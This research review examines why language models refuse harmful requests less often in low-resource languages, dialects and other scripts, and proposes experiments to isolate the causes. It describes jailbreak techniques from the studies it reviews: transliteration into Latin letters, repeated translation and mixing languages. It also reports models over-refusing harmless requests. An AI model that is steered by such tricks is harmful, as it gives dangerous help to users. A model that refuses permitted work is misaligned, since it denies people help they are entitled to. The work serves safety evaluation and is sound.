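Lemofouet and colleagues tested safety examples in Hausa, a language that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can barely write. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations to the 3,000 corrected examples cut the model's refusal rate for harmless requests from 40.5% to 24.5%. It also raised the share of replies to harmful prompts in passable or good Hausa from 32% to 45%. Rough translations can evidently be useful, which is some evidence against blaming translation for the weak results in Shen and colleagues' experiment. However, the Hausa examples came from Google Translate, while Shen and colleagues used a small open model to translate theirs.

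The model may have improved partly because it was trained on more Hausa text. Its replies to harmless prompts also improved, although most remained poor. When a language has very little pretraining text, 10,000 safety examples also serve as useful general text, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model lacked safety examples in particular.

Lemofouet and colleagues then applied DPO, and the refusal rate for harmless requests dropped to 11.0%. But the quality of the Hausa collapsed, with 94% to 95% of the replies to harmful prompts rated low. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between Δ(y⁺) and Δ(y⁻), so a model can lower it by making the harmful reply much less likely without becoming any better at writing the refusal. If Δ(y⁺) is 0 and Δ(y⁻) is −5, the loss is the same as when they are 2 and −3.

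Because the harmful refusal rate was already 100% before any of this training, the experiment can't show whether safety examples restore refusal in Hausa.

### The cost to harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model less helpful with harmless requests, and by different amounts in different languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compares models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed, using harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. It measures the loss of helpfulness in each language as the share of comparisons in which GPT-5-mini judged the version without the refusal direction more helpful.

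Safety training made Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B safer by similar amounts in English and the other languages, but it reduced their helpfulness more outside English. Outright refusals explained most of the difference on the hardest prompts but little of it on the rest. When both versions answered, the one with safety training tended to give less complete answers with fewer usable steps, which a test that counts only refusals would miss.

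Qwen3-32B had the opposite pattern. Its loss of helpfulness was larger in English (57.4%) than in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai (44% to 56%). Yoon and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to safety training that often failed to take effect outside English. Speakers of those four languages also got less protection.

Yoon and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which contradicts their summary that non-English users consistently face a larger penalty. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from its base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They then trained one version on 20,000 more multilingual instructions and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The penalty from the safety examples was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because both versions wrote it too badly.

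Besides the difference in safety, one of the two versions saw more non-English text. That should have made it more helpful outside English and so increased the measured loss of helpfulness there, yet the loss was still smaller than in English. English safety examples evidently changed the model's English replies the most. Which users lose more helpfulness therefore depends partly on the languages of the safety examples, and a developer who adds Thai examples to improve refusal should expect some loss of helpfulness in Thai too.

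One way to limit refusals of harmless requests is to train on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues built such a set in 44 languages by removing the dangerous words from harmful prompts, translating what was left, and filling the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. They report that training on it made models more resistant to attacks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. However, safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones, often because a prompt still seemed harmful with the harmless terms filled in.

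### Adding general text

No published study appears to have varied the amount of general training text in one language while keeping the safety training the same, and then measured refusal in that language.

The order of training would matter in such an experiment, because further training can weaken refusal even when the new material is harmless. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on harmless examples in nine languages. Compliance with harmful prompts rose as much as fourfold. The change depended on both the language of the examples and the language of the test, and it did not track the models' general ability. *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of models adapted for telecommunications, warns of a similar risk when developers continue pretraining on specialised text. Researchers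 who add Yoruba text to a finished chatbot could therefore see refusal fall even if the model understands Yoruba better. They should instead add the text to the base model and do safety training afterwards.

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, came close to the missing experiment. They continued pretraining Gemma 3 on English mixed with either Māori or Chichewa, a language of Malawi. The Chichewa mixture had about 433 million tokens. Two-thirds of it was in Chichewa, and half of that was machine-translated from English. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on Chichewa tests of knowledge, reasoning and translation rose from 40.0 to 51.8, slightly above that of an unmodified Gemma 3 three times its size. Much of the model's weakness in Chichewa was therefore due to too little training text in the language.

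Zamir and colleagues measured bias and toxicity in English, not refusal in Chichewa or Māori. On these English tests, the adapted models at first did much worse than Google's chat version of Gemma 3. On ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model scored 42.5, compared with 81.5 for Google's version. This gap doesn't mean that Chichewa text eroded the model's safety, because Zamir and colleagues started from Google's base model, which had not gone through the training that produced the chat version.

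They recovered most of the loss by merging the two models. If G is the list of numbers that make up the base model, C the list for Google's chat version and E the list for the Chichewa model, the merged model is

G + 0.4(C − G) + 0.6(E − G).

The merged model combines 40% of the changes that Google made after pretraining with 60% of the changes from the Chichewa training. It scored 77.6 on ToxiGen and kept most of its gains in Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues caution that merging alone is unlikely to make a model safe in many languages.

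Testing refusal in these models would be fairly easy, since Akinode and colleagues already have harmful prompts in Chichewa that native speakers corrected. If the merged model refused more of them than Google's chat version did, without refusing more harmless requests, the extra Chichewa text would be the likely reason, because the merged model contains only part of Google's safety training. If refusal did not improve, the cause could be the weaker safety training or the text itself. Zamir and colleagues removed toxic and harmful material from the text, so the model may never have learned the Chichewa words for the things it is supposed to refuse.

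## What do dialects, creoles and changes of script reveal?

Comparing closely related languages or dialects is a rough substitute for the missing experiment with general text. Two such varieties share most of their grammar and vocabulary, but one may have far more text online, a different alphabet or more standardized spelling. If a model refuses harmful requests in one and answers them in the other, their shared grammar is unlikely to be the reason.

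Comparisons between dialects, creoles and scripts are natural experiments, so researchers don't control what else changes. A variety with little text usually has few safety examples as well. A different alphabet also means different tokens, which can prevent a model from using what it learned from a better-documented related language, as Gaber and colleagues found with their two copies of English.

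### Tajik and Persian

Speakers of Tajik and Persian can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian the Arabic one. There is also much more text in Persian. The Tajik National Corpus has about 58.4 million words, which Ivanova describes as relatively small for training a language model.

Three studies used PolyRefuse's harmful prompts, but none tested both languages. The table's first column comes from Ivanova, the second from Wang and colleagues, and the third from Aziz and colleagues. WildGuard, an open model that classifies replies, judged the replies in the first two columns, and GPT-4o-mini judged those in the third.

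| Harmful prompts not refused (%) | Alphabet | Qwen2.5-14B, WildGuard | Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 4.9 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | – | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 24.7 | – | – |
| Persian | Arabic | – | – | 33.0 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 61.5 | 74.0 | 56.5 |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 87.9 | – | – |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 92.0 | – | – |

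Tajik and Persian are 59 points apart, but the model and the judge also differ. For Yoruba, with the same model and prompts, WildGuard's figure is 17.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. Subtracting that difference from the Tajik figure would still leave a gap of about 41 points. The difference in model size probably hides part of the gap, since the larger model was safer in both English and Yoruba. Other models did at least as well in Persian, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 68.0% of the prompts and Gemma-2-9B refused 92.3%.

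The comparison is still only suggestive. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Persian rather than Tajik, so prompts softened in translation could also account for some of the Tajik figure.

If a test on a single model confirmed the gap, neither grammar nor the alphabet alone could explain it. Persian has nearly the same grammar as Tajik, and the smaller Qwen model refused 86% of the prompts in Russian, which is also written in Cyrillic. The model was probably trained on plenty of Persian and plenty of Cyrillic text, but little Persian-like text in Cyrillic. More Tajik text would supply what is missing, so a confirmed gap would be good evidence of data scarcity.

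Researchers could learn more by also converting the Tajik prompts into Persian script and the Persian prompts into Cyrillic, then giving all four sets to one model. If the model refused the converted Tajik prompts as often as the original Persian ones, its training would be enough for it to refuse them but would not carry over to Cyrillic spelling. If it still answered the converted Tajik prompts, the cause would more likely be Tajik's own vocabulary or a poor translation. The conversion would introduce some errors, because Persian script leaves out most short vowels and Tajik Cyrillic includes them.

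Belarusian and Russian are also close relatives, and they share an alphabet. Qwen2.5-14B complied with far fewer harmful prompts in Belarusian than in Tajik, even though Belarusian has fewer speakers. This may be because the model can apply what it learned from Russian text to Belarusian, but can't apply what it learned from Persian text to Tajik. However, Belarusian also has more text and tools of its own than Tajik. A shared alphabet is not enough, because the model did almost as badly in Bashkir as in Tajik, although Bashkir, a Turkic language, uses Cyrillic and has many Russian loanwords.

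### The same words in different letters

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) changed the script and kept the language the same. They machine-translated 385 harmful English prompts to cover 18 languages, including English, and then transliterated them (wrote the same words in another alphabet). They tested three small open models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B. In another version, they translated each prompt into the target language, back into English and into the target language again.

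| Harmful prompts not refused (%) | Plain translation | Repeated translation | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, Aya-Expanse-8B | 14 | 51 | 98 |
| Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 48 | 99 |

Writing the Korean and Hindi prompts in Latin letters almost eliminated refusals. The model, grammar and vocabulary were the same as with plain translation, so Korean or Hindi grammar can't have caused the models to stop refusing.

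Too little training is a likely cause, since models are trained on far less Korean in Latin letters than in Korean script. More text would help with that, but it wouldn't restore information that the new spelling leaves out. For example, many Chinese words with different characters are spelled the same in Latin letters without tone marks, so even a perfect reader would find some sentences ambiguous. Hindi loses much less information. Many Hindi speakers already type it in Latin letters, though an automatic converter may not spell words as they do.

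The figures of 98% and 99% may overstate how often the models gave harmful answers. The researchers discarded replies that were very short, contained invalid characters or were in an unexpected language, but they counted a fluent reply that missed the point as a successful attack. Ifebi and colleagues think the models lose the meaning of transliterated prompts. If so, many of the replies were probably deflections.

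Some of the other results suggest a processing error. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so conversion to Latin letters should hardly change it, except perhaps by removing accents. Yet the share of Yoruba prompts that Qwen failed to refuse reportedly fell from 75% to zero after conversion. Qwen's reported rate for transliterated Russian is 48 points below its rate for English, so the English rate would have to be at least 48%. Wang and colleagues measured an English rate of 9.6% for the same model on a similar set of prompts. Ifebi and colleagues treat these low rates as real, but an error seems more likely and could also have affected the Korean and Hindi results.

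Repeated translation more than tripled the share of prompts that the models failed to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the translations made the wording more natural, and so made the requests harder to recognise as harmful. The requests may also have become less harmful with each translation.

### Harmful words in an English sentence

In a third version, the researchers translated only the words that made each prompt harmful and left the rest in English. Llama failed to refuse 82% of the mixed prompts with Yoruba words, compared with 100% of the prompts written entirely in Yoruba. For Zulu, the figures were 85% and 97%.

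English grammar therefore restored few of the refusals. This suggests that Llama's main problem is with the Yoruba and Zulu words for the harmful act rather than the sentence structure, and it could probably learn those words from more text. The method may exaggerate the effect, though, because a fragment translated out of context may not fit the sentence around it. The remaining English can also look harmless, in which case a model that can't interpret the rest has no evidence that the request is harmful.

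Mixing languages doesn't always make harmful answers more common. It didn't in Akinode and colleagues' tests, perhaps because more of the revealing words stayed in English.

### Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba

Nigerian Pidgin is a creole, a language that grew out of contact between other languages. Much of its vocabulary comes from English, while Yoruba is unrelated to English. Pidgin has no standard spelling. According to a study that Anyanwu and colleagues cite, it also has less language technology than any other major Nigerian language. If only the amount of text in the language itself mattered, models should do no better in Pidgin than in Yoruba.

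Anyanwu and colleagues tested this with 400 harmful prompts, 100 each on hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing English test sets and wrote 228 about Nigerian situations. A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin from scratch, and a Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation.

Two native speakers of each language rated whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. A third person settled disagreements. The published rates come from a 30% sample, or 120 replies for each model in each language, so differences of about 10 points could be due to chance. Each cell in the table gives the rates for English, Pidgin and Yoruba, in that order.

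| English / Pidgin / Yoruba (%) | Refused | Harmful answers | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 67 / 55 | 13 / 12 / 6 | 98 / 98 / 92 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 / 37 / 1 | 18 / 23 / 41 | 50 / 55 / 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 36 / 0 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 68 / 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 27 / 1 | 13 / 28 / 1 | 99 / 87 / 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 8 / 0 | 34 / 46 / 11 | 82 / 50 / 8 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 4 / 0 | 60 / 48 / 25 | 68 / 52 / 28 |
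| Average | 36 / 30 / 10 | 26 / 31 / 19 | 79 / 68 / 40 |

On average, the models understood 68% of the prompts in Pidgin and 40% in Yoruba, and they refused three times as many in Pidgin as in Yoruba. Text in a related language evidently helps a lot. This supports measuring effective data rather than counting only text in the language itself. The result doesn't rule out intrinsic difficulty, because a tokenizer built mainly from English also suits Pidgin better than Yoruba.

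The models were unsafe in Pidgin even though they understood it. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts but gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. Its harmful answers rose by 15 percentage points while its refusals fell by only 7, so at least half of the additional harmful answers replaced harmless answers rather than refusals.

Most of the overall increase in harmful answers in Pidgin came from prompts about cultural stereotypes, where the rate rose from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin. For harmful instructions, the models refused 52% of prompts and gave harmful answers to 27% in both languages. If the models generally had trouble understanding Pidgin, they should have refused fewer of these prompts too. Safety training about stereotypes may carry over to Pidgin less well than training about dangerous instructions, or the raters of the Pidgin replies may have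 been stricter about stereotypes.

In Yoruba, refusals fell sharply in all four categories, as we would expect if the models often misunderstood the prompts. The low rates of harmful answers are misleading for the same reason. Llama 3.3 70B refused nothing, understood 31% of the prompts and gave harmful answers to 31%. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the prompt.

The ratings of understanding are not fully reliable. They imply that GPT-4o Mini understands Yoruba better than English, which is implausible. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the raters probably marked many of those refusals as showing no understanding. They must have treated Gemini's refusals differently, because Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts but scored 98% for understanding. Still, GPT-4o Mini clearly understood a good deal of Yoruba, since it gave harmful answers to 41% of the Yoruba prompts.

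Gemini understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, so a language model can learn to read Yoruba well. Aya 101 understood only 28% of them and answered some by repeating a greeting, although Cohere trained it on 101 languages, including Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues suggest that its training data contained little of each language because it covered so many. Part of the problem is that Aya 101 is a weak model, since it also understood only 68% of the English prompts.

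### Dialects of widely used languages

Dialects of Chinese and English provide little evidence that models refuse less reliably just because a language variety is unfamiliar. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner on 50 harmful prompts in English, Mandarin and plain translations into Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese. The models complied with no more than 8% of the prompts in any of these versions.

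*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes a "dialect jailbreak" in African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Haq and Saldías asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The instructions were in a dialect, in standard English, or in standard English with a statement of the user's race or nationality, gender and job. Gemma refused some of these requests, but Qwen refused none.

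The large drop in refusals appears only in comparison with the prompts that stated an identity. Gemma avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, 630 times (28%) when the user claimed to be a Black man, 116 times (5.2%) when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times (4.3%) when it was in standard English with no stated identity. The study therefore shows that stating an identity can change a model's behaviour, but not that African American English weakens refusal.

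Singlish lowered the number to 16 (0.7%). But Gemma was completing ordinary sentences, not responding to harmful requests. Only 38 of its 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were outright refusals. Only the instruction was in Singlish, and the researchers wrote it with help from a language model rather than from native speakers. The Singlish wording may simply have made the task clearer to Gemma.

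A dialect can be scarce in training data even when the standard language is not. Haq and Saldías cite research by Deas and colleagues that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it. Haq and Saldías also cite a study in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on text in this dialect. Neither finding shows whether models refuse harmful requests less often in the dialect.

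### Spelling

Nonstandard spelling plausibly makes input harder for a model, because a small change can alter all of a word's tokens. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) give the example of *coffee*, which is one token for BERT, an early Google language model. The misspelling *cofee* becomes three tokens, *co*, *fe* and *e*. BERT receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to learn separately that these three pieces together mean the same as *coffee*.

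Researchers altered English text in nine ways and trained BERT further on each version, using up to 26,415 sentences. They then measured how often it correctly filled in a missing word. The table shows this accuracy as a percentage of BERT's accuracy on unaltered text after the same amount of extra training.

| Change to the text | No extra training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
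|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar consonants swapped, such as *p* and *b* | 4.4 | 6.5 | 31.5 | 39.4 |
| Every letter replaced by the next in the alphabet | 3.8 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| Words replaced by more specific ones | 0.1 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 62.0 |
| Prefixes and suffixes exchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29.8 | 74.9 |

The last tenfold increase in data helped much less with changed letters than with changed words. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that more data is not the solution for spelling variation. If the same is true of today's chatbots, training a finished model on dialect text might do little to improve its refusals.

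However, the experiment doesn't show that a new spelling is hard to learn in itself. Replacing every letter with the next one only relabels the alphabet, so a model trained on such text from the start, with a tokenizer built from it, should learn it as easily as ordinary English. The difficulty comes from giving new spellings to a model whose tokenizer was built for the old ones. Even the largest training set had only about half a million words, and the method adjusted a small part of the model. BERT is also much smaller than current language models.

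Inconsistent spelling is a different problem, because it would remain even with a suitable tokenizer. Suppose writers of Pidgin spell a word in three ways, equally often and unpredictably. Each spelling appears only a third as often as a single standard one would, so the model needs more text to learn all three. Even with unlimited text, the model couldn't predict which spelling a writer will use, which adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the irreducible loss each time the word appears. This doesn't have to affect refusal, since a model can learn that all three spellings mean the same thing.

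Spelling is therefore more likely than grammar to be a source of intrinsic difficulty, though a model could probably overcome it with more data. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having too few safety examples. Qwen3 32B's results in Pidgin come closest, because the model understood most of the prompts but gave harmful answers more often than in English. Training it on Pidgin safety examples would directly test whether it lacked them.

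## Which experiments would show which cause dominates?

Training a model on Pidgin safety examples would test one cause in one language. To compare all the causes, researchers would have to vary the general training text, the safety examples, the tokenizer and the form of the language one at a time in otherwise identical models. No published study appears to have done this for refusal, but most of what such a study would need already exists.

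### The core experiment

Each model would learn French and one test language. French would take the place of English in real chatbots, as the language with plenty of text from which refusals can carry over. English could then be a test language, with some models trained on a lot of English text and others on very little. The other test languages might be Yoruba, Hausa, Khmer, Tajik, Bashkir and Burmese, which come from six different families. Because French resembles English more than it resembles Khmer, researchers should repeat a few runs with Japanese instead of French.

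The researchers would translate one collection of English documents into every test language, so that the content is the same. They would train each model on either 1 or 100 gigabytes of it, measured in the original English. Translating this much text would require machine translation, which is poor in some of these languages, so they should also train a few models on text that speakers wrote. Those documents would differ between languages, so the researchers would have to scale the amount of text by each language's byte premium. *Goldfish* (2024) has released text scaled this way for 350 languages, with up to 1 gigabyte for each before scaling.

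The amount of French should stay the same when the amount of Yoruba changes. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained small models on ten copies of English that were identical except that each had its own tokens. When every copy had 10% of the text, perplexity was about 36. When one copy had half of the text, perplexity in the others fell to about 33, even though each of them now had less than 6%. Extra French could therefore offset some of the effect of having less Yoruba.

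A reasonable model size would be 1.3 billion parameters, which Seto and colleagues used when training on translated text. Their longer runs used about 200 billion tokens, roughly equal to five passes over 100 gigabytes each of French and the test language. Shorter runs would be risky because some gaps they measured early in training had nearly disappeared by the end.

Every model would then train on 10,000 safety examples in French. Half of the models would also get 10,000 safety examples in the test language, and the other half would get 10,000 ordinary instructions in it, to keep the amount of text equal. Yoon and colleagues made a similar swap, but used only English safety examples and a single pretrained model. The training should include no safety examples in any third language, because Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training in 44 languages helped almost as much in other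 languages as in those 44.

Each test language has four conditions, with ample or scarce general text and with or without safety examples in that language. All four are necessary because the two shortages can interact. Suppose a model refuses 45% of harmful requests with neither addition, 50% with more text alone, 50% with safety examples alone, and 88% with both. Someone who tested each addition only separately would conclude that neither helps much.

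### English cut down and English rewritten

The fairest comparison for Yoruba with 1 gigabyte of text is English with 1 gigabyte. If the model refuses about as rarely in both, Yoruba adds little difficulty at that amount of text. In a two-copy version of the experiment, Schäfer and colleagues gave one copy of English 90% of the text and the other 10%. Perplexity was 22.5 in the larger copy and 32.8 in the smaller. The copies are equally hard by construction, so the whole difference comes from the amount of text.

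Researchers can also change only the form of the text while keeping its content and amount fixed. They would use rules to rewrite the English documents, safety examples and test prompts into an artificial variety of English, then train on that instead of the original.

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-tested tool for changing grammar. It rewrites standard American English using up to 189 documented features of 50 English dialects. One rule turns "He speaks English" into "He speak English". Researchers can adjust how often each rule applies. Native speakers checked 92 of the rules often enough to score them, and 74 were more than 95% accurate. But errors accumulate when several rules change one sentence, and only 66.1% of the rewritten questions in Indian English were fully correct. The tool leaves out creoles and keeps the standard vocabulary, so a harmful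 request would still contain the usual English words for a weapon or a scam.

Other generators change the words as well. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, built one with separate settings for how much to change sounds, word endings, function words and content words. At a setting of 0.5, for example, half of the common word endings change, each in the same way wherever it occurs. Two varieties made with the same settings can differ in difficulty, depending on which words change, so the researchers averaged over several to get stable trends. In the study proposed here, each repeat of a training run could use a newly generated variety.

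Random misspellings would be a poor substitute for the regular differences between related languages. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a translation model on standard text altered either at random or in the regular ways that related languages differ. On real low-resource relatives of the standard languages, training on random changes raised the translation score by 0.4 points on average, and training on regular changes raised it by up to 4.1.

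The study also needs a language variety that researchers have deliberately made harder, for example by spelling many words in several unpredictable ways and merging others into a single form, so that some sentences become ambiguous. If the experiment can't detect this added difficulty, finding no difficulty in Khmer would be only weak evidence that Khmer isn't harder.

Rewriting can unbalance the data. When *DiaLLM* (2026) used Multi-VALUE to convert training examples into three kinds of English, some conversions failed, leaving about 11,800 examples in Australian English and 18,400 in Indian English. Keeping only the items that convert in every variety fixes the imbalance, but it can distort the mix of harms. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators, filtered 14 categories of harmful prompts this way. It lost a disproportionate number of the most graphic prompts because the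 language model used to translate prompts into dialect refused to translate them. Rule-based conversion avoids such refusals, so it is safer for this purpose than a chatbot.

None of these varieties represents real speakers. *VALUE* (2022), the forerunner of Multi-VALUE, warns that dialects are not as fixed as such rules suggest, and *Lost in the Request* (2026) describes its rewritten requests as synthetic stress tests. But for this study, an artificial variety has an advantage over a real dialect because researchers can control how much of it the model is trained on. *Trans-EnV* (2025) found that existing models do worse in English dialects further from standard American English, but those dialects may also be rarer in training data.

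### What to measure

Native speakers would sort each model's replies into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and deflections. The prompts should include harmful requests and harmless ones that closely resemble them. Native speakers should write or correct both kinds and confirm that the harmless ones really are harmless.

To measure comprehension, the researchers would ask the model to restate each request in French and to answer matched harmless questions. They would also give the questions to people, in case some translations are harder than others. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) made this comparison and found that accuracy varied more between languages for GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 than for people. None of the three models was most accurate in English.

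### What each cause predicts

The table shows what should happen in language X if a single cause explained its whole gap with English. Intrinsic difficulty means the difficulty that remains after changing the tokenizer. An asterisk marks a result that more than one cause predicts.

| Sole cause of the gap | More general text in X | Safety examples in X | English cut to 1 GB of general text | Rewritten English with full data | Tokenizer built for X | Native-speaker prompts and labels |
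|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scarcity | Gap closes | Gap stays* | English falls to X's level | Matches English* | Gap stays* | Gap stays* |
| Safety-data scarcity | Gap stays* | Gap closes | English stays ahead* | Matches English* | Gap stays* | Gap stays* |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Gap stays* | Gap stays* | English stays ahead* | Trails English* | Gap stays* | Gap stays* |
| Tokenizer cost | Gap stays* | Gap stays* | English stays ahead* | Trails English* | Gap closes | Gap stays* |
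| Measurement error | Gap stays* | Gap stays* | English stays ahead* | Matches English* | Gap stays* | Gap closes |

Every cause except intrinsic difficulty would produce at least one result that no other cause would. Researchers can establish intrinsic difficulty only by elimination, if a gap between languages remains when they have equal training text, equal safety examples, a suitable tokenizer and sound measurement. Researchers could therefore easily mistake an overlooked problem, such as badly translated training text, for intrinsic difficulty.

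Rewritten English gives some protection against this mistake because its content comes directly from the English originals. If it still does worse than the original English after getting its own tokenizer, its form must be harder for the model. But this test can only reveal difficulties that the rewriting rules introduce, so English rewritten with Indian English grammar can't show whether tone marks make Yoruba harder.

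### How many prompts, runs and languages?

To detect a difference between two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 80% and 90%, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 prompts per condition. Distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 900 prompts. Testing whether text and safety examples reinforce each other takes about twice as many prompts per condition as a simple comparison, because it compares two differences.

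Showing that a gap has closed takes more prompts than detecting one. If both true rates are 90%, researchers need about 600 prompts per condition for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 5 points.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but versions of the same request are not. Neuwinger and colleagues make up to 15 versions of each request in each language by rephrasing it and changing the key terms. 200 requests can therefore yield up to 3,000 prompts per language, but if the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 375 independent prompts. The versions are still useful, because testing only one choice of terms per phrasing missed roughly half of the phrasings that could draw an unsafe answer.

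Testing more prompts gives a more precise refusal rate for one trained model, but a second model trained the same way from a different random starting point may refuse more or less often. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) ran each training condition three times, and average accuracy on some dialect tasks had a standard deviation of more than 2 points across runs. If the standard deviation for refusal rates were 5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 7 points, and a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Five runs per condition would reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

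A claim about low-resource languages in general also depends on how many languages the study includes. If each language were equally likely to give either result, five languages would all agree about 6% of the time, and six about 3% of the time. A study therefore needs at least six languages to reach significance at the 5% level, even if all of them give the same result.

The core study covers English, two rewritten Englishes and six other languages, each with two amounts of text and five runs per amount, for a total of 90 pretraining runs. Another 40 runs would give every language except English its own tokenizer, with ample text only. Because the models are small, all 130 runs would take roughly 3% of the computation used to train Apertus 70B, a large open model from Switzerland, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Judging the replies would be harder. Each run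 leads to two safety-trained models, and testing each model on 400 prompts would produce 104,000 replies in total. Native speakers would probably have to label a random sample from every condition, which would then be used to correct the rates from an automated judge.

### Results that would refute each explanation

The gap to explain is the difference in refusal reliability between English, with its full training text and safety examples, and language X, with 1 gigabyte of text and no safety examples. A cause accounts for most of this gap if removing it closes more than half. The shortages of text and safety examples can both pass this test if the model needs more of both, so researchers should measure the effect of removing each shortage with the other already removed.

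| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining scarcity explains most of the gap | In models with safety examples in X, going from 1 to 100 gigabytes of text closes less than half of it |
| Safety-data scarcity explains most of the gap | In models with 100 gigabytes of text in X, adding safety examples closes less than half of it |
| Intrinsic difficulty explains most of the gap | Less than half of it remains once X has as much text and as many safety examples as English |
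| Tokenizer cost explains most of the gap | A tokenizer built for X closes less than half of it |
| Measurement error explains most of the gap | More than half of it remains when native speakers correct the prompts and label the replies |

If a gap remains at 100 gigabytes, the researchers would need to train on at least one larger amount to find out whether more text would shrink it.

### Cheaper versions

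Starting from an existing model would avoid pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus is a good candidate, which Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) released with its data scripts, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuning examples. The Apertus models were trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not English. They also give harmful answers more often outside English. Neuwinger and colleagues measured a rise from 8.5% to 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 8.5% to 13.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

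Researchers could continue pretraining the base model on different amounts of Yoruba text, such as 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 gigabytes, then give every version the same safety training. If scarce text is the cause, versions trained on more Yoruba should refuse harmful requests in Yoruba more often. This experiment can't remove text the model was already trained on, so it can't test the effect of training on less English, and it leaves the tokenizer unchanged.

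The versions with less Yoruba should get extra text in a language the model already knows well, to separate the effect of Yoruba from that of further training. Srivastava and Chiang included a similar control when they trained Llama-2-7B on German with random spelling changes. Accuracy at recognising what a speaker wants, averaged over German dialects, rose from 61.1% to 71.2%. Training on unaltered German raised it to 65.4%, so more than two-fifths of the gain did not depend on the spelling changes.

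An even cheaper experiment would vary only the safety fine-tuning data. One group of models would get machine-translated examples, a second would get the same examples after native speakers had corrected them, and a third would get examples that native speakers wrote themselves. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of translation errors. Comparing the second and third would show whether local content matters, provided that both sets of examples cover the same kinds of harm. If none of the examples helped, the experiment could not distinguish between scarce pretraining text and intrinsic difficulty as the cause.

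To test the tokenizer, researchers could replace part of its vocabulary with pieces of Yoruba or Khmer words and continue training the model. They would train a control on the same text with the old vocabulary. The new entries start out untrained, so the swap will make the model worse at first. If it later refuses harmful requests in that language more reliably than the control, the old tokenizer was part of the problem. If it doesn't, it might just need more training.

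Srivastava and Chiang ran a milder test. They continued training a model with the same words split into tokens in varying ways. This did better than ordinary continued training on only two of nine dialect tasks. But the vocabulary didn't change, so better tokens could still help.

### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can measure how often a deployed chatbot refuses in different languages and dialects. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes that auditors use Multi-VALUE to create dialect prompts, so they need only ordinary access to the chatbot. To find the cause of any differences, auditors would also need information that developers rarely publish.

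| What developers would publish for each language | What outsiders could test with it |
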